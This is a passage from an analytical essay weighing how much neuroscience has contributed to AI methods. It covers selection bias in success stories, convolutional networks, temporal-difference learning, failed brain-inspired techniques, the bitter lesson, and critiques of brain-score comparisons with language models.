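Research on timescales in the brain came before the HRM, and Wang and colleagues say it inspired the design. They also built on earlier engineering. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) points out that Wang and colleagues place the HRM in the same line of work as the Universal Transformer, which already combined repeated refinement with learned stopping.

The brain finding led to a design with two modules that run at different speeds, but it did not determine the number of levels or the ratio between the speeds. Gamma waves are roughly 4 to 25 times as fast as theta waves, while the HRM's fast module runs twice for each update of the slow one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

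That choice caused little of the HRM's gain, most of which came from the outer loop. Feedback in the brain could be an argument for the loop too, but engineers already had a reason to try it from the Universal Transformer. Later results with the TRM and its successor show that separating a slowly changing answer from fast-changing working notes can help on Sudoku with 1,000 training puzzles, largely because it limits overfitting.

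It remains unclear whether the gain would carry over to today's leading systems. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that solve one type of puzzle, and Han's larger language models combined the two speeds with other changes. *Mela* (2026) brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience to try to overcome a limit of the TRM, which got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau added layers. Showing that the hierarchy helps would require a control with the same gates, computation and tuning but only one speed.

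## The record across the field, including the failures

Dropout, attention, experience replay, noise pretraining and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model are a poor sample for estimating how often brain-inspired ideas succeed, because a method usually has to work before many people write about it. To calculate a success rate, we would need to count all the ideas researchers tried, including those they gave up on.

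### Why lists of successes mislead

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas. The brain inspired 40 of them, and 10% of the ideas succeed whatever their origin.

| Origin of the idea | Tried | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Elsewhere | 60 | 6 | 10% |

A review of neuroscience's contributions to AI would describe the four successes in the first row. Even if every story were accurate, the list would give an engineer no reason to choose an untried idea from the brain over another untried idea. The list's length depends on how many brain-inspired ideas people tried as well as on how good the ideas were. If researchers had tried 200 and 5% had succeeded, the list would have ten entries.

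Relabeling ideas after the results are known causes a further error. Suppose 4 of 40 brain-inspired ideas and 6 of 60 others succeed, which is 10% of each group. If two of those six other successes are described as brain-inspired once they are famous, the counts become 6 of 42 (14%) and 4 of 58 (7%). Brain inspiration then appears to double the success rate, although it made no difference. The disputed origins of dropout and attention suggest that such relabeling does happen.

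Published histories tend to list only the successes in the first row. *NeuroAI*, Zador's essay in The Transmitter, covers learning through changes in synapses, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and dropout. The only brain-inspired method it describes as falling out of use is Rosenblatt's perceptron, whose core idea survived. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that each of AI's major leaps was "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". One of their own examples, temporal-difference learning, contradicts this, because they say Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised it independently of the discovery about dopamine.

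Etter acknowledges a "long history of unsuccessful attempts" to build neuroscience into artificial networks, but suggests that the failures often reflect how little we understand about the brain. He may be right, but no record could ever count against the approach if we attribute every failure to our ignorance while still crediting the brain for every success. An engineer must also work with what neuroscientists know today, so failures caused by poor understanding still lower the success rate she should expect.

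### Convolutional networks

Gershman examined two of the most celebrated successes to see what the brain had contributed. The first was the convolutional network, whose units are identical copies that each look at a different patch of the image. For a row of pixels and patches three pixels wide, the output at position i is

yᵢ = f(w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂ + b)

with the same weights for every i.

Gershman accepts that Hubel and Wiesel's recordings inspired Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980. Yann LeCun and others turned the design into the first practical convolutional network in 1989, training it by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. But the recordings never showed identical copies of one cell. The cells differed in several ways, all of which Fukushima left out. Besides the differences in size already mentioned, some had a long narrow centre and wide flanks, some had a large centre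 and slit-like flanks, and some had only two regions side by side. In Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 study, 36 cells responded to only one eye and nine to either. The cells also differed in their resting activity and response to motion.

We can see how much the departure from biology mattered by considering a layer that takes in a 32 by 32 pixel image and has one unit for each of the 784 possible 5 by 5 pixel patches.

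| Design of the layer | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 802,816 |
| Every unit sees one patch and has its own weights | 19,600 |
| Every unit sees one patch and all share the same weights | 25 |

Restricting units to small patches, which Hubel and Wiesel's findings support, cuts the number of weights by a factor of 41. Sharing the weights, which the findings contradict, cuts it by a further factor of 784. The brain analogy therefore contributed a useful part of the design, but engineers got the larger reduction by departing from the analogy.

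One reply is that the brain may do something similar to weight sharing by other means. xcorr's *2022 in review* (2023) notes that neuroscientists know of no mechanism for sharing weights in the brain, which would require copying a change in one synapse to distant ones. But it also describes an experiment by Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt in which fully connected networks developed local filters like those of a convolutional network when trained on suitable inputs. Cells in the cortex might likewise come to resemble each other because they are all exposed to similar edges. If the remaining differences between them were unimportant, Fukushima would have idealised the biology correctly. The experiment used toy problems, though, and nobody in 1980 could have known from the recordings alone which variations to ignore.

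### Temporal-difference learning

Gershman's second history is about temporal-difference learning, which corrects predictions of future reward at every step. Sutton and Barto knew the research on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a bell comes before food.

Suppose an animal has learned that a bell predicts food, so that the bell has a value of 1. The experimenter then repeatedly shows it a light followed by the bell, with no food. A rule that compares predictions only with food would give the light no value. Temporal-difference learning compares the light's prediction with the bell's, and with a discount of 0.9 the first error is

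δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

so the light gains value. Animals do learn to respond to such a light.

Temporal-difference learning fits animal behaviour well, but Gershman doubts that the behaviour led to the algorithm. He compares Sutton and Barto's first major paper on conditioning, from 1981, with a chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm might have appeared in 1981. In the years between, Sutton and Barto slowly clarified the problem a learner has to solve when rewards come late. Others had used similar algorithms with some success, without knowing why they worked. Gershman concludes that animal learning inspired the method "only in a fairly weak sense" and that biology played very little part.

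The delay shows that the data were not enough by themselves, but they may still have been necessary. An interest in conditioning may be why Sutton and Barto worked on delayed rewards at all, and Gershman grants that they considered whether their learning rules were biologically plausible. But Arthur Samuel had already used the idea without drawing on animal research, in a 1959 draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of positions later in the game. Research on animals probably helped Sutton and Barto find and explain a method that others were approaching from engineering, which is a real contribution but a much smaller one than supplying the algorithm.

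Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, supports Gershman with the history of the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving object from noisy measurements. It corrects a prediction by a fraction K of the latest surprise:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

If a spacecraft's predicted distance is 100 km with a variance of 4, and a sensor reads 106 km with a variance of 8, the Kalman filter's gain K is 4/(4 + 8), so the new estimate is 102 km. Rudolf Kálmán published the method in 1960, and NASA engineers adapted it for flights around the moon because it needed little input from the crew. Cognitive scientists used it to explain human arm movements in 1995, and neuroscientists proposed a brain circuit for it in 2007. The engineers chose the filter because it suited the problem, decades before anyone compared it to the brain. But this is one more selected example,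 so it doesn't tell us how often a method comes before its brain analogy.

### Methods that failed or stalled

Filling in the rest of the table means looking at brain-inspired methods that reviews tend to leave out.

Capsule networks were Hinton's attempt to improve on convolutional networks, using ideas from human perception and the small columns of cells in the cortex. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents how likely an object is to be present, and its direction represents properties such as the object's angle. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the next layer and sends more of its signal to those for which its prediction agrees with other capsules' predictions, a process called routing. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported an error of 0.25% on handwritten digits, among the best results at the time. On the CIFAR-10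 photographs, however, their error was 10.6%, while the best convolutional networks were below 4%. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and others found that the routing procedures often did worse than sending signals uniformly or at random. This result was particularly damaging because routing was the main innovation. Capsules never became part of mainstream vision systems.

Spiking networks copy the all-or-nothing pulses of neurons. A spiking unit adds up its input over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change whether the unit fires, so the gradient that backpropagation needs is usually zero. Engineers get around this by treating the threshold as smooth during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, a family of language models with up to 76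 billion weights, adapted from existing transformers. In the smaller model, about 69% of the activity values were zero, which could save energy on suitable chips. Spiking has therefore reached a respectable scale, but the benefit it offers is efficiency, and much of the models' ability comes from conventional training.

Numenta, founded in 2005 by Jeff Hawkins and others, built software based on a theory of the neocortex. After twenty years, this work is still a research programme with specialised results. The company's main algorithm, hierarchical temporal memory, learned sequences with sparse patterns of active cells and was used to detect anomalies in data streams. Numenta later applied its work on sparsity to running transformers faster on ordinary processors. Its more ambitious programme continues in the Thousand Brains Project, whose researchers reported in 2025 that their system could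 recognise 77 household objects and their orientation in simulation.

Local response normalisation was used for a shorter time. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton included it in AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It reduces a unit's activity when units for other features at the same position are very active, which they compared to inhibition between neighbouring neurons. They reported that it lowered the error by 1.4 percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that it didn't improve their deeper network and used more memory and time. Engineers then moved to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its mean and variance over a batch of examples.

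Biologically plausible learning rules have had more encouraging results. Etter reports that sign symmetry, in which the feedback connections copy only the signs of the forward weights, has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases. Another family, target propagation, sends each layer a desired activity instead of an error. It relies on a learned function g that estimates which activity in one layer would produce a given activity in the next. Early versions struggled because g was inaccurate. Difference target propagation cancels part of the inaccuracy:

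target = h + g(next layer's target) − g(next layer's activity)

Suppose the next layer triples its input, the current activity h is 2, and the next layer should output 7.5 instead of 6, so the right target is 2.5. If g wrongly gives 3.1 for 7.5 and 2.5 for 6, the plain method sets a target of 3.1, while the corrected method sets 2 + 3.1 − 2.5 = 2.6. Refinements of this rule have come increasingly close to backpropagation's performance on image classification with the same networks. But Etter still considers backpropagation the state of the art, and a 2018 study by Sergey Bartunov, Hinton and others found that target propagation and feedback alignment performed far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

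Even the strongest conviction about the brain can lead to a method that engineers later abandon. In the 1980s Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random. It changes the weight between two units according to how often both are on together, first with data present and then without:

Δwᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ without data

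A synapse could plausibly follow this rule, since the rule needs information only about the two cells that the synapse connects. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton recalled that the algorithm was so elegant that they "were convinced that it had to be how the brain works". In 2006, a simplified version helped revive deep networks by pretraining them, but engineers stopped using it once they could train such networks directly.

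Recurrence, the use of loops, is a broader feature of the brain that machine learning now uses less. Training a recurrent network on text means sending an error signal back through the words one at a time. If the signal shrinks by 10% at each word, about 0.003% of it is left after 100 words. Transformers avoid this by processing all the words at once. Murray blames the long reliance on recurrence partly on engineers taking direction from the brain, but text also comes as a sequence, which was another good reason to process it one word at a time. According to an essay in The Transmitter, researchers are now reconsidering recurrent designs, partly to save energy, although the new designs often have little in common with neural circuits.

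A past forecast is a useful check because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the results. In 2017 Hinton told Clark that combining properties of spiking neurons with rapidly changing weights "might just make all the stuff we have today work better". The leading language models don't use spikes. Rapidly changing weights have done better, since a simplified form of self-attention is mathematically equivalent to them, but the transformer's inventors reached self-attention by another route. Hinton first built a small model with such weights in 1973, and about 43 years later he got a version working that learned everything.

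That delay supports the defence that some failed ideas may have come before the hardware they need. Paul Barham and Michael Isard argued in 2019 that existing software and chips ran capsule networks inefficiently, which made the networks hard to test at scale. A method can do worse than the alternatives because graphics processors are better suited to them. For an engineer who has to use those processors, this is still a failure, but it is weaker evidence against the idea.

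These cases don't provide a success rate either, because they were selected for having failed. They show that researchers have tried a fair number of brain-inspired methods, and that famous researchers, long funding and a detailed theory of the cortex don't guarantee a useful one.

### Where other parts of today's systems came from

Many essential parts of a modern language model have no origin in neuroscience.

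| Part | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Finds how each weight affects the loss | The chain rule of calculus; Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 |
| Residual connections | Make very deep networks trainable | Kaiming He and others, 2015, after finding that extra layers could make training worse |
| Adam | Adapts the step size for each weight | Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, 2014, building on earlier optimisation methods |
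| Layer normalisation | Keeps activities in a stable range | Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton, 2016, to avoid the drawbacks of batch normalisation |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | A data compression method from 1994 |

He and colleagues had noticed that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on its training examples, so overfitting could not be the cause. They made each block of layers add its result to its input:

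y = x + F(x)

If extra layers aren't useful, they can learn to make F zero. The slope of y is 1 + F′(x), so an error signal can also travel back through the addition without shrinking.

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and a running average v of g². Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.01 and another a steady gradient of 10, both move by about η per step, whereas with ordinary gradient descent the second would move a thousand times as far. Optimisers continue to improve without help from neuroscience. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025 with a trillion weights, used a version of Muon, which treats the update for a whole layer as a matrix and evens out its strength in different directions.

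One can find brain analogies for these parts too. In 2016, the year after residual networks appeared, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio compared them to the visual cortex. A careless historian could use that comparison to move residual connections into the first row of the table. David Rumelhart, a psychologist, worked with Hinton and Ronald Williams on the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular for neural networks. Interest in the mind led them to the problem, but brains probably can't carry out the solution they promoted.

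### Neural networks as a bet on the brain

A defender of neuroscience can object that this list starts too late. All these techniques apply to networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections, and that design came from the brain. Hinton told Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that twentieth-century AI had two approaches. Most researchers treated reasoning as the essence of intelligence and used logic as their model. The minority started from perception, intuition and movement, which people share with other animals, and tried to understand how changes in connections could produce them.

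The minority relied explicitly on the brain as evidence. In the Nobel Prize interview, Hinton said they knew that neural networks must be able to learn complicated things "because we've got a brain". Most people in AI thought that trying to learn everything in such networks was hopeless, and he says they basically refused to let the work into their journals. He compares this to geologists' rejection of continental drift. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, quotes him as saying that the Nobel Prize he shared in 2024 meant "we were right". Huckins draws a broader conclusion in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, writing that ChatGPT would not exist without neuroscience.

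Neural networks overtaking logic-based AI is the best evidence in favour of justifying methods by analogy to the brain. The prediction came decades before the result and most experts disagreed with it, so nobody can dismiss it as an after-the-fact analogy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neural networks had an 80% chance of overtaking logic-based AI if the brain is a good guide to the general design, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their success then favours the brain being a good guide by a likelihood ratio of 4.

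The success of neural networks supports the general claim that large networks with learned connections can produce intelligent behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about which other features of the brain are worth copying. The researchers who championed neural networks also believed in Boltzmann machines and hoped for much from capsules, and those more specific ideas did badly. Hinton advises young researchers to hold on to an unpopular idea until they know why it is wrong, but adds that "most ideas you have like that, you are wrong".

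Logic-based AI, which lost to neural networks, imitated deliberate human reasoning, so the contest was partly over which aspect of people to copy. Anyone who counts neural networks as a success for imitating natural intelligence should count logic-based AI as a failure of the same general strategy.

The verdict therefore depends on whether one counts paradigms or techniques. The brain inspired neural networks, the most important success in the field, but there are too few paradigms to calculate a meaningful success rate. Counting techniques gives many more cases, and the brain's contribution then looks modest. The right count depends on the decision. A government choosing between entire approaches to AI can reasonably give weight to the success of neural networks. For an engineer considering whether to add spikes or a second timescale to a working transformer, the record of techniques is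 the relevant one.

Zador and colleagues want neuroscience to supply the next paradigm. They argue that perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers each brought new abilities, that none came from scaling up earlier designs, and that most drew on neuroscience. They also say that academics generated these ideas and industry only scaled them. That last claim is wrong. Fukushima worked for the broadcaster NHK when he designed the neocognitron, LeCun's group worked at Bell Labs, and most of the transformer's inventors worked at Google. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, also has the weakest link to neuroscience. Their roadmap improves on a list of past successes by naming principles in advance. If sparse event-driven computation or learning on several timescales leads to the next major design, that will be much stronger evidence than another reinterpretation of an old one.

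### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay explains why a technique can look promising at first and disappear later. He argues that researchers design methods as if the available computation were fixed, although it becomes far cheaper over time. Building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use more computation. He considers search and learning the two most important general methods.

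He gives four examples. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that searched for edges or other features chosen by people.

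An early test can mislead. As a hypothetical example, suppose a method with a built-in structure has an error of 0.5C^−0.1, where C is the amount of computation, and a more general method has an error of 0.8C^−0.2.

| Computation | Error with built-in structure | Error of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 110 | 31% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 13% |

An experiment at the smallest size would correctly find a large benefit, but a developer who relied on that result at the largest size would choose the worse method. Small experiments on brain-inspired methods therefore need repeating at several sizes to see whether the benefit shrinks as size increases.

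Convolution has gone through such a test. Sutton noted in 2019 that modern vision networks had kept it. The next year Alexey Dosovitskiy and others at Google trained vision transformers, which have much less built-in structure specific to images. The transformers did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet set, but matched or beat them when pretrained on between 14 million and 300 million images. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind found that convolutional networks could match vision transformers when pretrained with a similar amount of computation. So convolution's built-in structure mattered much less once there was enough data, though it didn't become harmful.

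Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as human concepts of space or objects, and wants agents "that can discover like we can". He is not arguing against neuroscience as such. Learned connections and temporal-difference learning fit his advice because they are general methods for discovery, even though people link them to brains and animals. Capsules fit it less well because they build in an assumption about how objects and their parts relate. His argument gives a rough way to sort brain-inspired ideas. Those that let a system learn more from added data and computation have better prospects than those that build in what it would otherwise have to learn.

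The essay has the same weakness as the lists of neuroscience's successes, because Sutton chose examples that support him and left out general methods that failed. Evolving programs by random mutation and selection, for example, can use almost unlimited computation but has not become the main way to build AI. His lesson also helps least where computation or data can't grow, as in a hearing aid or a robot that learns from a few attempts.

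### Studies of influence

Citation studies can measure influence without relying on a historian's choice of examples. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a large database of publications going back to 1950 and found that early AI papers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. The team's summary on rahwan.me, *evolution of AI*, also reports that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

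This fits Gershman's view that AI now draws little on the study of minds and brains, but citations are an imperfect measure of influence. The share of papers that cite psychology can fall while their number grows. If 10% of 1,000 papers cite it in one decade and 2% of 20,000 do in a later one, the number rises from 100 to 400. Researchers also stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge, and few papers on neural networks still cite McCulloch and Pitts. Citations can also make influence look greater than it was, because an author may add a reference to neuroscience after designing the method.

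Two other studies measured AI's influence on neuroscience, so they don't show how much neuroscience helps AI. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, examined about 856,000 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2019 and found AI-related keywords in 3% of them overall and in about 10% at the end of the period. The papers with these keywords increasingly drew on mathematics, engineering and other technical fields. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, mapped the topics of a similar collection and found that AI had become closely connected with research on neurodegenerative diseases, but that AI tools from one subfield rarely spread to others.

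In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, led by Julian Michael, about 60% thought it likely that specific findings from linguistics or cognitive science would inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030. Only about 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field. These answers show that many specialists still expected useful ideas from the study of people, but the questions were about language and the mind more than neurons, and the respondents answered them before ChatGPT was released.

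A direct estimate of the success rate would need a different design. Researchers could take all the new methods from a few years of a major conference, record from the original papers whether each one cited a brain finding as its motivation, and check ten years later which were still in use. Fixing the labels at the start would prevent successful methods from acquiring a brain story later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20%, they would need about

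(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

methods in each group. The usual histories of neuroscience and AI rest on fewer than ten.

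## Brain resemblances found after a network is trained

Neuroscientists sometimes find that the brain does something engineers have already built into a machine. Researchers often count such a discovery in the method's favour, even though it came too late to inspire the method. Hassabis and colleagues called this validation and took it as a reason to persist with an algorithm. Gershman, who calls it convergence, suggests that neuroscience can serve as one more benchmark for AI.

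### When a match is informative

Convergence between engineers and evolution is convincing only if they reached the solution by separate routes and the match could easily have failed. Similarly, two witnesses who name the same suspect are more convincing if they haven't talked to each other and had many people to choose from.

Suppose neuroscientists find 30% of good algorithms in the brain and 10% of mediocre ones. A match is then evidence that an algorithm is good, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If engineers copied the algorithm from the brain, a match might turn up for 80% of good algorithms and 70% of mediocre ones, which lowers the ratio to about 1.1. A vague match, such as the fact that brains and networks both learn from errors, is just as weak because nearly any system that learns does this.

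The value of a match also depends on what engineers already know. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but it raises a probability of 99% only to 99.7%. A later match with the brain therefore adds little evidence for an algorithm that has already passed thorough direct tests.

### Dopamine and reward-prediction errors

The best-known match involves temporal-difference learning, which its inventors developed mainly to solve an engineering problem. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that its prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), behaved like the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the three conditions in the table. In the table, the reward is worth 1, γ is 1, and the cue comes without warning.

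| Condition | δ at the cue | δ when the reward is due | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a cue | | 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst at the reward |
| Reward after a familiar cue | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Burst at the cue, no change at the reward |
| Familiar cue, no reward | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst at the cue, dip when the reward is due |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A neuron that only responded to food would not be expected to fire less at a moment when nothing happens, so the match could easily have failed. The two routes were not completely separate, because these are conditioning experiments and Sutton and Barto had used their algorithms to model conditioning.

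The discovery changed neuroscience far more than engineering, because the recordings gave engineers no reason to change the equation. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon had already combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network and played backgammon competitively with top human players.

The dopamine recordings could still have given engineers a reason to persevere. According to Botvinick and colleagues, combining neural networks with reinforcement learning worked for backgammon but was disappointing elsewhere, because training often collapsed or stalled. In 2013, DeepMind showed how to make training stable with its Atari agent. An engineer who had read about dopamine in 1997 and followed the advice of Hassabis and colleagues would have kept working on such systems and been right to do so. But the recordings didn't show how to stop training from collapsing, which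 was the problem engineers had to solve.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts only the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced a form of distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each possible future reward is. One way to do this is to give the agent many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises.

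Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor raises its estimate by *a* times the error when the reward is higher than expected and lowers it by *b* times the error when the reward is lower. The estimate settles where the two effects balance, at 10*a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Predictor | a : b | Settles at | Error if the reward is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 : 4 | 2 | +4 |
| Neutral | 1 : 1 | 5 | +1 |
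| Optimistic | 4 : 1 | 8 | −2 |

If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should produce a positive prediction error in some cells and a negative one in others. In 2020, Dabney and others reported strong evidence for this in recordings from mice. They also reconstructed the distribution of rewards in the task from the cells' firing, including several of its separate peaks.

Here too, distributional learning made agents learn faster and perform better on a variety of tasks before anyone compared it with recordings of mouse neurons, and the recordings did not improve the algorithm. The benefit appears in deep networks but not in simpler learners that use tables or linear formulas, a difference that an engineer could not have learned from the match with the neurons.

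The result is a fairly good test of convergence. Dabney helped develop the algorithm and then looked for it in the brain, so the search was not independent, but the algorithm made a specific prediction that could have been wrong. The main uncertainty is how many other algorithms neuroscientists have looked for without success, since failed searches are less likely to be published.

### How researchers score a network against the brain

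Dopamine neurons could be compared with a single equation. Researchers who want to compare a whole network with a region of the brain usually calculate a brain score:

1. People or animals see pictures, read sentences or listen to stories while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The network receives the same material, and the researchers save the activity x₁, …, xₙ of the units in one layer.
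3. For each recording site, a regression finds the weights β that best predict the response, ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Because there are often more units than stimuli, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.
4. The regression predicts the responses to stimuli that it did not see during fitting, and the researchers correlate these predictions with the recordings.
5. They often divide the result by a ceiling, since no model can predict the noise in the recordings. In *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025), the ceiling comes from using some people's brain activity to predict other people's.

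A correlation of 0.24 with a ceiling of 0.30 gives a score of 80%. If the recordings are noisy, a model can score 100% even with a low correlation. Brain-Score, a public platform discussed in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, collects such tests and ranks models on a leaderboard.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and others applied the method to a convolutional network that had learned to recognise objects. Its top layer predicted just under half of the explainable variation in neurons near the end of the macaque's visual pathway, far more than earlier models did. According to Stanford News' *Deep learning comes full circle*, the researchers trained the network only to identify objects and compared it with the brain afterwards. But the network's design came from studies of the visual cortex, and Daniel Bear, a researcher in Yamins's group, said the match was "not entirely a coincidence, because one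 directly inspired the other". For the early visual areas, Gershman points out that newer models do only slightly better than an untrained network and remain well below the ceiling.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others scored 43 language models on how well they matched three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted words better also tended to match the brain better, and the researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Untrained transformers also scored surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that the architecture itself might be brain-like.

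### Shape and texture in vision models

Jeffrey Bowers and others argued in 2022 that researchers cannot tell from scores like these which features of an image produce the match. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's shape and skin texture appear together. A network that recognises elephants by their skin texture can therefore predict the responses of a brain that recognises them by their shape. Bowers and his colleagues called for experiments that separate such features, as psychologists do, and argued that networks fail many of these tests.

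In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others tested people and a standard network on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while the network chose the texture about 78% of the time.

Defenders of the networks replied that such failures show researchers what to fix. That is fair in this case, because a network became much more like people after training on images whose textures had been replaced with random painting styles. But the fix came from an experiment that manipulated the images, and a leaderboard based on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the problem.

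### Simpler explanations for language scores

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-examined Schrimpf's three sets of recordings. The original study had assigned individual sentences at random to fitting and testing, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. This is a problem because brain signals drift slowly. If the responses to four successive sentences are 5, 6, 7 and 8, anyone who knows the first, second and fourth responses can guess the third without reading the sentence.

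To measure the effect, they built a model with no information about language. It represented only which sentences, words or moments were close together in the same passage, sentence or story. With random assignment, GPT2-XL was not significantly better than this model on any of the three datasets. When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories together, the simple model's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

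They then measured how much of the remaining score came from simple features: the position of a word or sentence, the number of words and, for the passages, a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. These features accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 80% in the isolated sentences and nearly all of it in the stories. Position and word count alone accounted for more than 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained, which removes the main reason for calling the untrained architecture brain-like.

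The link between how well a model predicted words and how well it matched the brain also disappeared when the simplest models, which ignore context, were left out. So on these recordings, a higher brain score did not identify the better language model.

Hadidi and colleagues do not extend this verdict to the whole field. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one assigned the data at random in this way, and studies with longer stories and more data often find that better language models match the brain better. Small datasets may also put large models at a disadvantage. The effect of position may itself reflect the processing of meaning, since activity at some electrodes grows over a sentence as its meaning builds up.

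Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design to measure what training adds. Parra trained 25 small models, five on simple English stories and 20 on different forms of code. The table gives the average correlation with brain activity on held-out material.

| Recordings | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
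| Reading passages | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Reading single sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Training on English nearly doubled the network's brain-comparison score for passages and made no difference for word-by-word reading. For single sentences, the untrained network scored 84% as high as the English-trained one. Models trained on stories with made-up content words scored about as well on the passages, so the gain there did not depend on familiar words. Parra interprets the gain as evidence that training on English organises a network's activity in a way the brain comparison can detect, "not as a mechanism shared with people".

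Evidence from protein models also suggests that training on language matters. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), models trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences scored 0.03 or less on similarity to brain activity, while the weakest model trained on text with the same objective scored 0.23. So some of the match is real and specific to language, but it need not come from how the network processes language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found a match in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but the scores did not vary across a network's layers as theories based on prediction or compression would suggest. The match may mostly reflect word meanings, which a network and a listener can both represent without computing them in the same way.

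*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia required a model to beat strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in the right places when a proposed mechanism is removed, and come close to the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 model-brain comparisons passed any of these tests. The method can detect a real match, at least in one dataset, where brain recordings from one session passed a version of the second test when compared with recordings from another. But only 35 of 414 initial comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity, so the network features Jia analysed were poor predictors from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that predict the brain well.

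Mismatches can also be useful. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that models were worst at predicting brain responses to passages about social and emotional situations and about how physical objects behave. Further training on these topics improved GPT-2 XL's match with those responses. But Gershman warns against reducing the brain to a single number for developers to optimise, because they could raise the number without making the system more like a brain in any way that matters.

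### Grid cells in navigating networks

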